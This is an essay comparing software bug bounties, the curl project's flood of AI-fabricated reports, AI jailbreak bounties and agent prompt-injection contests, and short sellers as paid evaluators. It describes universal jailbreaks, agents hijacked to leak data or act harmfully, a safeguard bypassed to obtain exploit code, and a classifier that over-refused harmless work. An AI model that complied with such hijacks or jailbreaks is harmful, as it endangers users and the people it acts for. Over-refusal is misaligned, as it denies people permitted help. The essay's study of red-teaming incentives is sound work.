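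Atefi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, sorting reports on Chromium and Firefox by whether they came from inside or outside the organisation. Chromium's insiders contributed 13,137 reports and outsiders contributed 12,221. Insiders most often found a program reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often found code that used memory the program had already released. Finished versions of the browser accounted for 79% of outsiders' reports and half of insiders'.

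This is good evidence that bounty hunters add something to an internal team. It doesn't show which group is better value, since nobody gave the two the same software, time and budget, and the internal team also used automated tools. Wang and colleagues likewise leave open whether Google's staff would have found the expensive flaws anyway. No experiment has yet compared a bounty with a testing firm under those conditions, which is the comparison a buyer choosing between them needs.

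Bug bounties can miss the kind of flaw that attackers want most. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. However, the numbers are small, and attackers naturally prefer serious flaws.

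### What happened at curl

curl is a free program, with an accompanying library, that moves data across the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. Its bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, and ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

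For years the programme worked well. Stenberg's six-year tally, posted under his username bagder (2025), lists 520 reports, of which 78 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. Only 11 carried the label "AI slop", meaning plausible nonsense from a language model.

The decline began in late 2024 and accelerated in 2025. Stenberg (2025) complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July, AI slop made up about a fifth of the year's reports and only about 5% of all reports were real. Three or four of curl's seven security team members looked at each report, for half an hour to three hours each. Even with three people spending half an hour each, finding one real vulnerability now took the team 30 hours of reading, compared with 10 hours when 15% of reports were valid. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

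Some reports were good enough to fool an expert for a while. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration program and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl. Stenberg thought the $10,000 prize explained why submitters labelled every report critical.

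Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or a little more than $1,100 each, so on price alone it did as well as Chrome's early programme. He hoped that without the money, people would have no reason to send "made up lies".

Other projects cast doubt on that explanation. HackerOne told Stenberg that Ruby, Node and Rails, which also offered bounties, had seen no comparable surge over the same year, so a bounty is evidently not enough to cause one. A surge can evidently also happen without a bounty. When Stenberg spoke at a conference on open-source software, an audience member described a 600% rise in reports at a project that had never paid for any.

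The effect of ending curl's bounty was unclear in the first weeks. On 4 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that it might not make much difference. On 12 February, he said in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, that reports had fallen but some slop was still arriving. By the end of the month the flow had "dried out substantially", but curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, and he could not tell which change was responsible. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

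The reports then improved, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that the slop had gone. A daily.dev summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), puts the valid-report rate at about 15% to 16%, with signs of AI assistance in nearly every report.

| Period | Reward | Reports arriving | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | $500 to $10,000 | 520 in total | 15% |
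| January to early July 2025 | $500 to $10,000 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | More than one a day by late May | About 15% to 16% |

The table doesn't show that money attracted the bad reports or that removing it brought back the good ones, because AI tools improved in the same months. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, told Stenberg in a poll that they were seeing the same change, which suggests that the tools mattered more than anything curl did. Without a similar project that kept its bounty and used the same reporting system, the effect of the money can't be separated from that of other changes.

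The curl case shows that many people will report real flaws without a reward from the project, though others may pay them. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week devoted to curl, as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. *Daniel's week*, 12 June 2026, reports that this work produced 22 issues, one of which had been confirmed as a vulnerability by then. Eighteen vulnerabilities were awaiting announcement at the time, so most had come from elsewhere. This is some evidence for the missing comparison between hired testers and volunteers, but one engineer's week is far too little to settle it.

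### When valid reports become the problem

Good reports also overloaded curl. By late May, the project was receiving reports at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Unlike a fake report, a real one creates more work after it has been checked, because maintainers must patch the flaw, investigate when it first appeared, and publish an advisory.

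Many of the new reports described real bugs but were wrong about their importance. According to Stenberg (2026), about 43% of reports earlier in the year described "just a bug". One AI scanner produced 45 findings, of which five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and only one was completely wrong. The scanner was very good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at judging which ones would help an attacker, and bounties pay according to that judgement.

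The vulnerabilities were mostly minor. In May, Stenberg noted that every curl vulnerability from the past few years had been rated low or medium, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. But he later brought a release forward to 14 October because one of the 22 flaws it would fix was "rather significant" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

If AI makes flaws easy to find, a fixed reward for each one attracts reports of more real flaws than the sponsor can pay for or fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, cut its own rewards and paused in 2026, and the bounty platform Bugcrowd also faced a flood of reports. Stenberg would rather have companies that rely on curl buy support contracts, so that the project could hire more developers. A bounty pays only for finding flaws, so it doesn't add capacity to fix them.

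### Attempts to keep bad reports out

Before curl stopped offering rewards, it tried most of the easier remedies. It asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them publicly worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

HackerOne's reputation scores failed for a similar reason. A rejected report lowers the sender's score, but this hardly matters to a newcomer who can start again under another name, even though it matters to an established hunter. Limits on how many reports an account may send have the same weakness unless accounts are hard to create. Stenberg's requirements for a good reporting system therefore include both a minimum account age and a limit on the number of reports.

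Laszka and colleagues analysed such rules in 2016, when the invalid reports still came from people. A platform can demand a minimum share of valid reports or limit how many a hunter sends. Both rules give hunters a reason to check their work before submitting it, but treat everyone alike. Suppose a platform requires half of a hunter's reports to be valid. A hunter whose reports are already 80% valid has no reason to improve, while one whose reports are only 20% valid must leave, even if those valid reports include flaws that nobody else would notice. Laszka and colleagues prefer incentives that let each hunter choose how much checking is worthwhile. Their proposal assumes that checking takes effort and that hunters know how reliable they are. Many of curl's reporters in 2025 seem to have believed what a chatbot told them, and better-tailored incentives would have done little for someone who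 couldn't tell a real flaw from an invented one.

A fee for rejected reports, which made fabrication unprofitable in the earlier example, would also discourage such honest mistakes. Stenberg considered a refundable fee but rejected it, partly because taking payments from many countries and handling refunds and disputes would have been more work for a small team, and HackerOne had no system for it. He also worried that a fee would drive away people with genuine findings. A company with an accounts department could handle the payments more easily than it could avoid losing those people.

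Automation is most promising where a machine can test the claim. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes how a market for flaws might work, including a rule that every report must contain a program that exploits the flaw, so that verification is quick. Running such a program on a clean copy of curl would have exposed the imaginary HTTP/3 attack without anyone reading the fake debugging output. It would help less with the 43% of reports that describe real but harmless bugs, because someone would still have to decide whether the behaviour matters. The AI scanner got that decision wrong 36 times out of 45.

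### Reading security from the price of a flaw

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security by the price of a flaw, because a count of flaws is a poor measure. It defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can't observe that cost directly, but it can find bounds on it by offering rewards.

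Suppose a company offers $250 for any new flaw in its product, repairs each one reported, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Schechter argues that the cost to break is then at least $250, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have taken the money. If the company can also buy a flaw in a rival's product for $100, the rival's cost to break is at most $100, and the company can advertise that its own product is safer. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw, so that the rival couldn't repair it.

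A fixed reward may be higher than necessary, so Schechter would start low and raise it until someone reports a flaw. In Ozment's worked example, the reward starts at $100, rises by $1 an hour and returns to $100 after each report. If two weeks pass without a report, it reaches $436. A hunter who could find a flaw at a cost of $200 might wait for a higher reward, but not for long, because only the first report earns anything and a competitor may get there first. The reward at which hunters report flaws therefore follows the cost of finding them, and it should rise as the easy ones disappear. The company saves money but learns about some flaws later than it could have.

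The lower limit depends on competent people knowing about the offer and finding it worth their time. If hunters respond only weakly to pay, as Sridhar and Ng's results suggest, an unclaimed reward may mean that they find the product boring. Even a sound lower limit may not be reassuring, because a popular product protects information worth far more than any bounty. Ozment accepts this but thinks that criminals would often struggle to turn the information into cash, and that the price would still be useful for comparing products.

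The upper limit has a different weakness, because Schechter assumes that someone who sells a flaw to a company for $100 would have sold it to a criminal for the same price. Since February 2026, people have been reporting vulnerabilities to curl for free. By Schechter's reasoning, breaking curl would cost nothing, and curl would be less secure than almost any product whose maker pays for flaws. But these people presumably would not help a criminal for free, so the price they accept is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

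Prices also go out of date. A reward that nobody claimed in early 2025 showed what flaws cost to find with the tools of the time. The curl project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities in nearly seven years of paying for them. A year later, its reporters had better tools, and it expected to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before the middle of the year, although most of its code had not become worse. A company that used the price of a flaw to measure security would have to keep the offer open, keep enough skilled hunters interested, and repeat the measurement whenever the tools improved.

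## Bounties and contests for flaws in AI systems

A developer that offers a bounty for flaws in an AI model must first define what counts as a flaw. The maintainers of curl can usually trace a reported bug to faulty code and repair it, but an AI model can give dangerous help without any faulty line of code. Bounties usually target jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The largest rewards for jailbreaks go to universal ones, where a single method works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

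In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, AI researchers proposed bounties for finding biased and unsafe behaviour in AI systems, but warned that too few people might take part to provide much assurance. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' photos. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, then studied how bounties could cover algorithmic harms more widely.

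Developers were slower to pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic already ran an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, and in August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in mid-2025, only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. Google paid for some kinds of abuse but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. OpenAI had let researchers apply for early access to its models but had announced no payments. It launched its own bounty for universal jailbreaks, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), in July 2025.

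### What developers pay for now

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty, one of its two bounties for AI safety, to the public. The program is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It covers cases where an outsider's text hijacks an agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. It does not cover jailbreaks.

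The other bounty is private and concerns biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer five biosafety questions with a single jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. For conventional security flaws, OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

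Anthropic also runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a top reward of $25,000. The top reward had risen to $35,000 by June 2026, according to the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

Google created a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists main rewards of $20,000 for flaws that cause a flagship product to take harmful actions, $15,000 for flaws that allow sensitive data to be stolen, and up to $5,000 for lesser problems. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000.

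| Programme | Top reward | What earns it | Who can take part | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Not given in the launch announcement | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions, leaked company information, account abuse | The public | Six rewards by about June 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak on biosafety questions | Approved applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | None in the announcements |
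| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | A universal jailbreak on biological questions | Approved applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Hours and finds for some rounds |
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Harmful actions, data theft, stolen models and similar | The public | Over $430,000 paid by October 2025 |

### What paid outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic published the most detailed results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper describes a safeguard in which separate AI models check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, this prototype of the safeguard refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical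 to sell.

Anthropic built a less restrictive version of the safeguard and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the safeguard and 4.4% with it. In February 2025 the company invited the public to spend a week trying to get past this version on eight questions. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

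Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak, that another was a borderline case, and that the other two had not found one. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent by all participants, and the other 335 earned nothing. These results don't show that the prizes led to the discoveries, because Anthropic announced the prizes two days into the test, and the winners may have needed several days anyway.

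The outsiders found one method that worked on every question. Anthropic's automated test had not shown this because it measured how often individual attempts got through, and a low success rate does not rule out such a method. Anthropic updated its original announcement with the result ten days after posting it.

The two rounds also show how little a clean result can mean. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public test. The chance of finding none in h hours is then

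P(none) = e^(−h/3700)

which is 44% for 3,000 hours. The first round could easily have come up empty even if the prototype had been no stronger than its successor. The rate itself is a rough guess because it comes from a single find, and participants in the public test had an automatic grader that gave them quick feedback. Real attackers would not have that help.

### Fable 5 and the flaw that no bounty covered

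When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that outside bounty hunters had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation, 1,000 hours of testing would find no universal jailbreak about 76% of the time even in a system as weak as the one in the 2025 public test. Fable's safeguards may well be far stronger, but the bounty alone was too short to show it. The British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, so salaried evaluators apparently got further than the bounty hunters.

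Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

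Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argues that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds some evidence, reporting that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were very strong. The company had a lot of money at stake, but others can easily repeat its comparison with other models.

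Even if Anthropic was right about the danger, its launch assessment had not prepared readers for a narrow flaw taking the product off the market. Anthropic had said in the assessment that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which remained true. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives hunters no reason to report narrower ones.

In response to Amazon's finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking, although its announcements do not mention a reward.

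### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI had paid for six reports under its Safety Bug Bounty, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI publicly announced it, so it is unclear how long outsiders had been able to look for flaws.

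The essay's best guess is that there were only six because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. It also suggests that too few people may have known about the bounty or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Another possibility is that skilled hunters worked elsewhere, since the evidence on software bounties indicates that they go where the top rewards are. A hunter who might earn $172,000 for a conventional security flaw has little reason to spend weeks on something that may bring in $250. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the others.

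When OpenAI doubled the reward for its biology bounty in July 2026, it did not say whether anyone had won the first $25,000. If nobody had, the higher offer might mean that the safeguards were hard to beat, but if several people had found partial jailbreaks, it might mean that OpenAI urgently wanted to find the rest. Schechter's idea of measuring security by the price of a flaw depends on outsiders knowing whether anyone has claimed the reward.

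Google's bounties have covered flaws in AI products since 2023. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company had paid more than $430,000 for such flaws by October 2025. Expert Insights reports that Google paid nearly $12 million for vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2024 alone, so AI was still a small part of its bounties. The AI payments show that outsiders found flaws worth paying for, but not whether Google's own testers would have caught them or whether Google revised any safety assessment as a result.

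### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs public contests in which people compete to make AI agents misbehave in simulated workplaces. The British AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the spring 2025 contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports its results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a smaller contest in late 2025, in which contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing.

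| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the spring contest, every model failed repeatedly at every kind of task. In the later contest, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

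The prices per success are far below the roughly $1,100 that curl's bounty paid for each vulnerability, but they aren't directly comparable because several successes can exploit the same flaw. Many contestants used variations on the same attack, and some attacks worked on several models. Discoveries in software bounties usually slow down over time, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, presumably because contestants could keep scoring with methods that already worked.

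The contests handle triage well, the task that overwhelmed curl. The organisers define each harmful action in advance, so software can usually check whether the agent took it. In the late 2025 contest, participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and about 13% succeeded. That is close to curl's rate over the first six years of its bounty, but in the contest programs and an AI judge did the checking. The drawback is that contestants can only find the failures that the organisers thought to include.

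Developers also had less influence over the verdicts than they do in their own bounties. In the spring contest, the British and American government institutes coordinated the judging, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the British institute. In the later contest, Gray Swan hid the models' names so that nobody could favour a particular model. Staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic helped write the later study, and Gray Swan earns money from developers. These ties are a reason for caution about a ranking with an Anthropic model at the top, though the hidden names and automatic checks would have made favouritism difficult.

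Neither set of success rates measures how often the models fail in ordinary use. Contestants in the later contest chose which models and tasks to work on, and they could see the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers seldom can. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Both contests also used their own scenarios rather than repeating the developers' tests, so they show that the models had many weaknesses but not how many of those the developers had missed.

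People nevertheless now use the results when they assess new models. Gray Swan turned 4,700 attacks from the spring contest into a standard test. Many of these attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. The developer Reflection AI included the recurring contest among the safety tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). A developer can still leave such a test out of its report, but it cannot easily change the published results of a contest that someone else ran.

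The prizes are growing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a contest that began in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

### How the rules can bring the optimism back

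A developer that pays for flaws decides which ones to pay for and what to disclose about them. Suppose a system has ten flaws and outsiders find six. Two are out of scope, so nobody reports them. Triagers reject one. The developer pays for the other three, fixes them and keeps them secret. The system now has seven flaws and the published assessment still lists none, so the assessment's optimism (missed flaws minus false alarms) has fallen from ten to seven.

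A bounty makes users safer only through the repairs that follow from it. That added safety is a good reason to run one, but users know no more about the remaining risks than before. If the developer announces that hundreds of outsiders have tested the system, users may trust it more than they should.

#### Scope

The widest exclusion in public bounties is for jailbreaks. Anthropic's public security bounty, for example, excludes all issues with the content of its models' outputs and provides an email address for reporting them. Developers have practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. OpenAI wants reports that lead to a specific fix, and a jailbreak often has none. It also doesn't want to pay for reports that a model used rude language or gave information anyone could find with a search engine. Google told researchers that a vulnerability reward programme was the wrong way to deal with such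 problems, although it still wants to hear about them.

These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify excluding the dangerous ones. Even if a developer can't fix a flaw quickly, it needs to know about the flaw before deciding whether to release the model, and its customers need to know too. The private biology bounties show that a company can define a dangerous jailbreak narrowly enough to pay for it.

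OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also requires agent-hijacking attacks to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this threshold is far too strict. The paper treats it as a rule for all reports, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to agent hijacking. The objection is strongest for those attacks. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, about 1,000 of them are hijacked, yet the attack falls well short of the threshold.

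The essay's preferred rule would pay for a flaw that occurs even once. But triage cannot confirm a flaw that never recurs, and paying for it would invite fabricated reports. Even a 50% rule is hard to apply fairly. If a checker makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of failing the check, while one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing. A fairer rule would require researchers to report how often the flaw occurred in a stated number of attempts, and would pay more for frequent or more harmful flaws. OpenAI's rules go partway towards this because, as the essay notes, they allow for less reliable attacks with a serious effect if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

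#### Entry and secrecy

Restricting entry to experienced applicants keeps out the kind of reports that overwhelmed curl's volunteers and gives a developer time to improve its procedures. *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (Axios, 2024) reported that Anthropic planned to open its bounty more widely after learning from the first submissions. But credentials are a poor guide to who will succeed. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The June essay suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment, and Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges that can lead to paid work.

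Non-disclosure agreements restrict participants far more. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant can't tell the public that a jailbreak exists, or even that OpenAI rejected a report. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign similar agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. Apollo Research, by contrast, kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its embedded work at OpenAI.

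The danger of publishing a working method for getting help with biological weapons is a reason to keep the method secret, but not to withhold the number of people who tried, the hours they spent or how many succeeded. Anthropic published these figures for its 2025 tests. Dziemian and colleagues went further and published success rates for 13 named models. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and sent the full data to the British and American government institutes. They publicly released only 95 attacks, none of which worked on the closed commercial models.

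#### Rejection

The result of a jailbreak contest can depend on what the organizer counts as a jailbreak. In Anthropic's public test, four people obtained all the forbidden answers, but the number of universal jailbreaks could have been one or two, depending on how the company classified a borderline case. Anthropic paid all four and explained each decision, so readers can judge the classifications for themselves.

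Outsiders had less evidence to judge by after Fable 5 launched, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on dangerous subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. That definition is sensible, and hackers have reasons to exaggerate, but Anthropic was judging a claim that would embarrass it if true. Under the rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic also decides at its sole discretion whether a vulnerability exists.

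A shared severity scale could make such decisions more predictable. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks related to hacking, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can learn of it

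The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Judges may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This protects against lenient judgement at the end, though a lenient judge could still give low scores at the start.

A jailbreak scores zero for severity if other widely available tools can already do the same thing, whatever else it does. Anthropic's example is the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect it. This is a good way to decide how urgently to respond but a poor way to record whether safeguards work, because the same failure is rated less serious whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic says the behaviour that Amazon uncovered was available from many other models,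 so it would presumably score close to zero. An honest assessment would count such failures separately from their severity.

### Flaw reports and legal protection

Many people find flaws without taking part in a bounty, and they may not know whom to tell or whether the developer will sue them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which summarises a proposal by 34 authors from AI, law, security and social science, says that many researchers keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw. Terms of service add to the legal risk, because a ban on reverse engineering or automatic data collection can also cover honest research.

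The proposal has four parts. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and states how often the bad output appears. Stating the frequency would help with the reproducibility problem, since it replaces a pass mark with a measured rate. Developers would promise not to take legal action against anyone who had followed the developers' research rules. They would also set up channels that accept anonymous reports, and they would pay for a wider range of flaws than security bugs. A central office would pass each report to every company affected and tell the public after a delay.

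Developers have since adopted parts of this proposal, though not necessarily because of it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of some harms that are not security vulnerabilities. Under the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. But Anthropic decides who has acted in good faith, and the bounty excludes jailbreaks, so the promise offers little protection to researchers who study what the models say. Researchers must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they disclose a vulnerability, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Longpre and Appel propose that the central office set the delay before disclosure and handle requests to extend it.

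That office does not yet exist in the proposed form. Its closest equivalents are the government institutes that receive Gray Swan's full contest data, and Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Both leave out most of the companies that build products on other developers' models.

The contests have strengthened the case for such an office by showing that attacks on one model often work on others. Anthropic lets participants in its security bounty report similar vulnerabilities to other companies and says it will never try to stop them. The published terms of OpenAI's biology bounty don't include this permission, so a participant who finds a jailbreak and suspects that it also works on a rival's model would apparently need OpenAI's permission to warn the rival.

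## Short sellers and rewarded whistleblowers in finance

Short sellers who think a listed company is hiding a problem can bet that its share price will fall and then publish their evidence. They don't need anyone's approval, whereas participants in OpenAI's biology bounty need the company's approval and must keep their findings secret. In the United States, employees who report fraud to the government can also earn a share of the money it recovers. Both groups are evaluators who profit from finding flaws, and economists have checked how often their accusations are correct.

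### How a short sale can pay for an investigation

Suppose a short seller borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. Three months later the price is $40, so the short seller buys 1,000 shares for $40,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $10,000, minus a borrowing fee of about $2,500 at a yearly rate of 20%. If the price rises to $120 instead, buying the shares back costs $120,000, and the short seller loses $70,000 plus the fee. The possible loss has no upper limit. A put option, the right to sell shares at a fixed price, also gains value when the price falls, but its buyer can lose only what the option cost.

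These profits can pay for research. Suppose an investigation costs $60,000 and has a 30% chance of uncovering something that will lower the share price by 20%. An investigator who shorts $1 million of shares before publishing such a discovery makes $200,000. The average profit is therefore $60,000 per investigation, which just covers the cost if borrowing the shares is free. If the discovery would lower the price by only 2%, the investigator needs a $10 million position to break even. Short sellers therefore look for problems that shareholders will care about, which may not be the ones that do the most harm.

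Investors who discover that a share is overpriced would normally keep quiet while they trade. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2014) describes small short sellers who publish their findings instead. They can't afford to push the price down themselves, so they take a modest short position and release a detailed report for free. If the report convinces existing shareholders, they sell and the price falls. On the day of a report, trading by existing shareholders rose by 415% on average, but short selling did not increase unusually.

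### The optimism of bank analysts

Analysts at investment banks write much of the research that these reports contradict. The banks also earn underwriting fees for helping companies sell new shares, so a bank can lose a client if its analyst judges the company harshly.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares with analysts at unconnected firms. The connected analysts made more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. One likely reason is that anyone can check an earnings forecast within months, while checking a long-term growth forecast takes years. Investors seem to have partly understood the bias, since share prices fell further when an underwriter's analyst said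 "hold" than when an unconnected analyst did, as if they took it to mean "sell".

The favourable recommendations were also less accurate. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of interest and the credibility of underwriter analyst recommendations*, found that shares in newly listed companies did worse after a "buy" recommendation from the company's own underwriter than after one from an unconnected firm. Unlike the issuer-paid rating agencies of the 1970s, the underwriters' analysts do not seem to have learned enough from closer contact with the company to offset their bias.

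### How often short sellers are right

Short sellers often suspect misconduct long before the public hears of it. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts. They measured abnormal short interest, which is short selling beyond what would be expected for a company of that kind. It rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose most where the misconduct was severe. The misconduct also came to light sooner when there was more short selling. Short sellers may have helped expose the fraud, or they may have chosen companies that were about to be caught anyway. Either way, their trading limited how far the false accounts inflated the share price.

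Ljungqvist and Qian followed 17 investigators who published 332 reports on 113 US-listed companies between July 2006 and December 2011. Share prices fell by about 8% on the day of a report and by 22% within three months, after subtracting movements in the wider market. The investigators' estimated profit over those three months was 18.2%, after adjusting for risk and deducting borrowing fees. This estimate does not deduct the cost of the investigations, but most of the investigators stayed in business.

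Official investigations later disproved the alleged facts in only 19% of cases, but more of the accusations may have been false without anyone disproving them. Exchanges delisted 35% of the targets, and 38% lost or replaced their auditors. These outcomes are also hard to interpret, because a damaging report can cause an auditor to resign even if the report is wrong. Bad publicity is unlikely to explain why 23% of the companies had to correct their past earnings.

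Investors did much of the sorting of credible reports from weak ones. Share prices fell significantly only when the investigator had a record of accusations that later proved correct. Reports made money if they contained new facts, such as recorded phone calls or video of an idle factory, but not if they only reinterpreted published figures. An investigator with a poor record therefore earned little from research they had paid for.

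*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) examined larger investors, covering 323 public campaigns by 53 hedge funds between 1996 and 2019. The targets' share prices fell by 7%, relative to what the market would predict, between 20 days before the announcement and 20 days after it, and the fall had grown to 10% by day 100. If the funds had been spreading false rumours, prices should have recovered as investors learned the truth. Appel and Fos found no evidence of manipulation. The targets were also more likely than similar companies to face lawsuits, dismiss their chief executives or leave the exchange because of bankruptcy.

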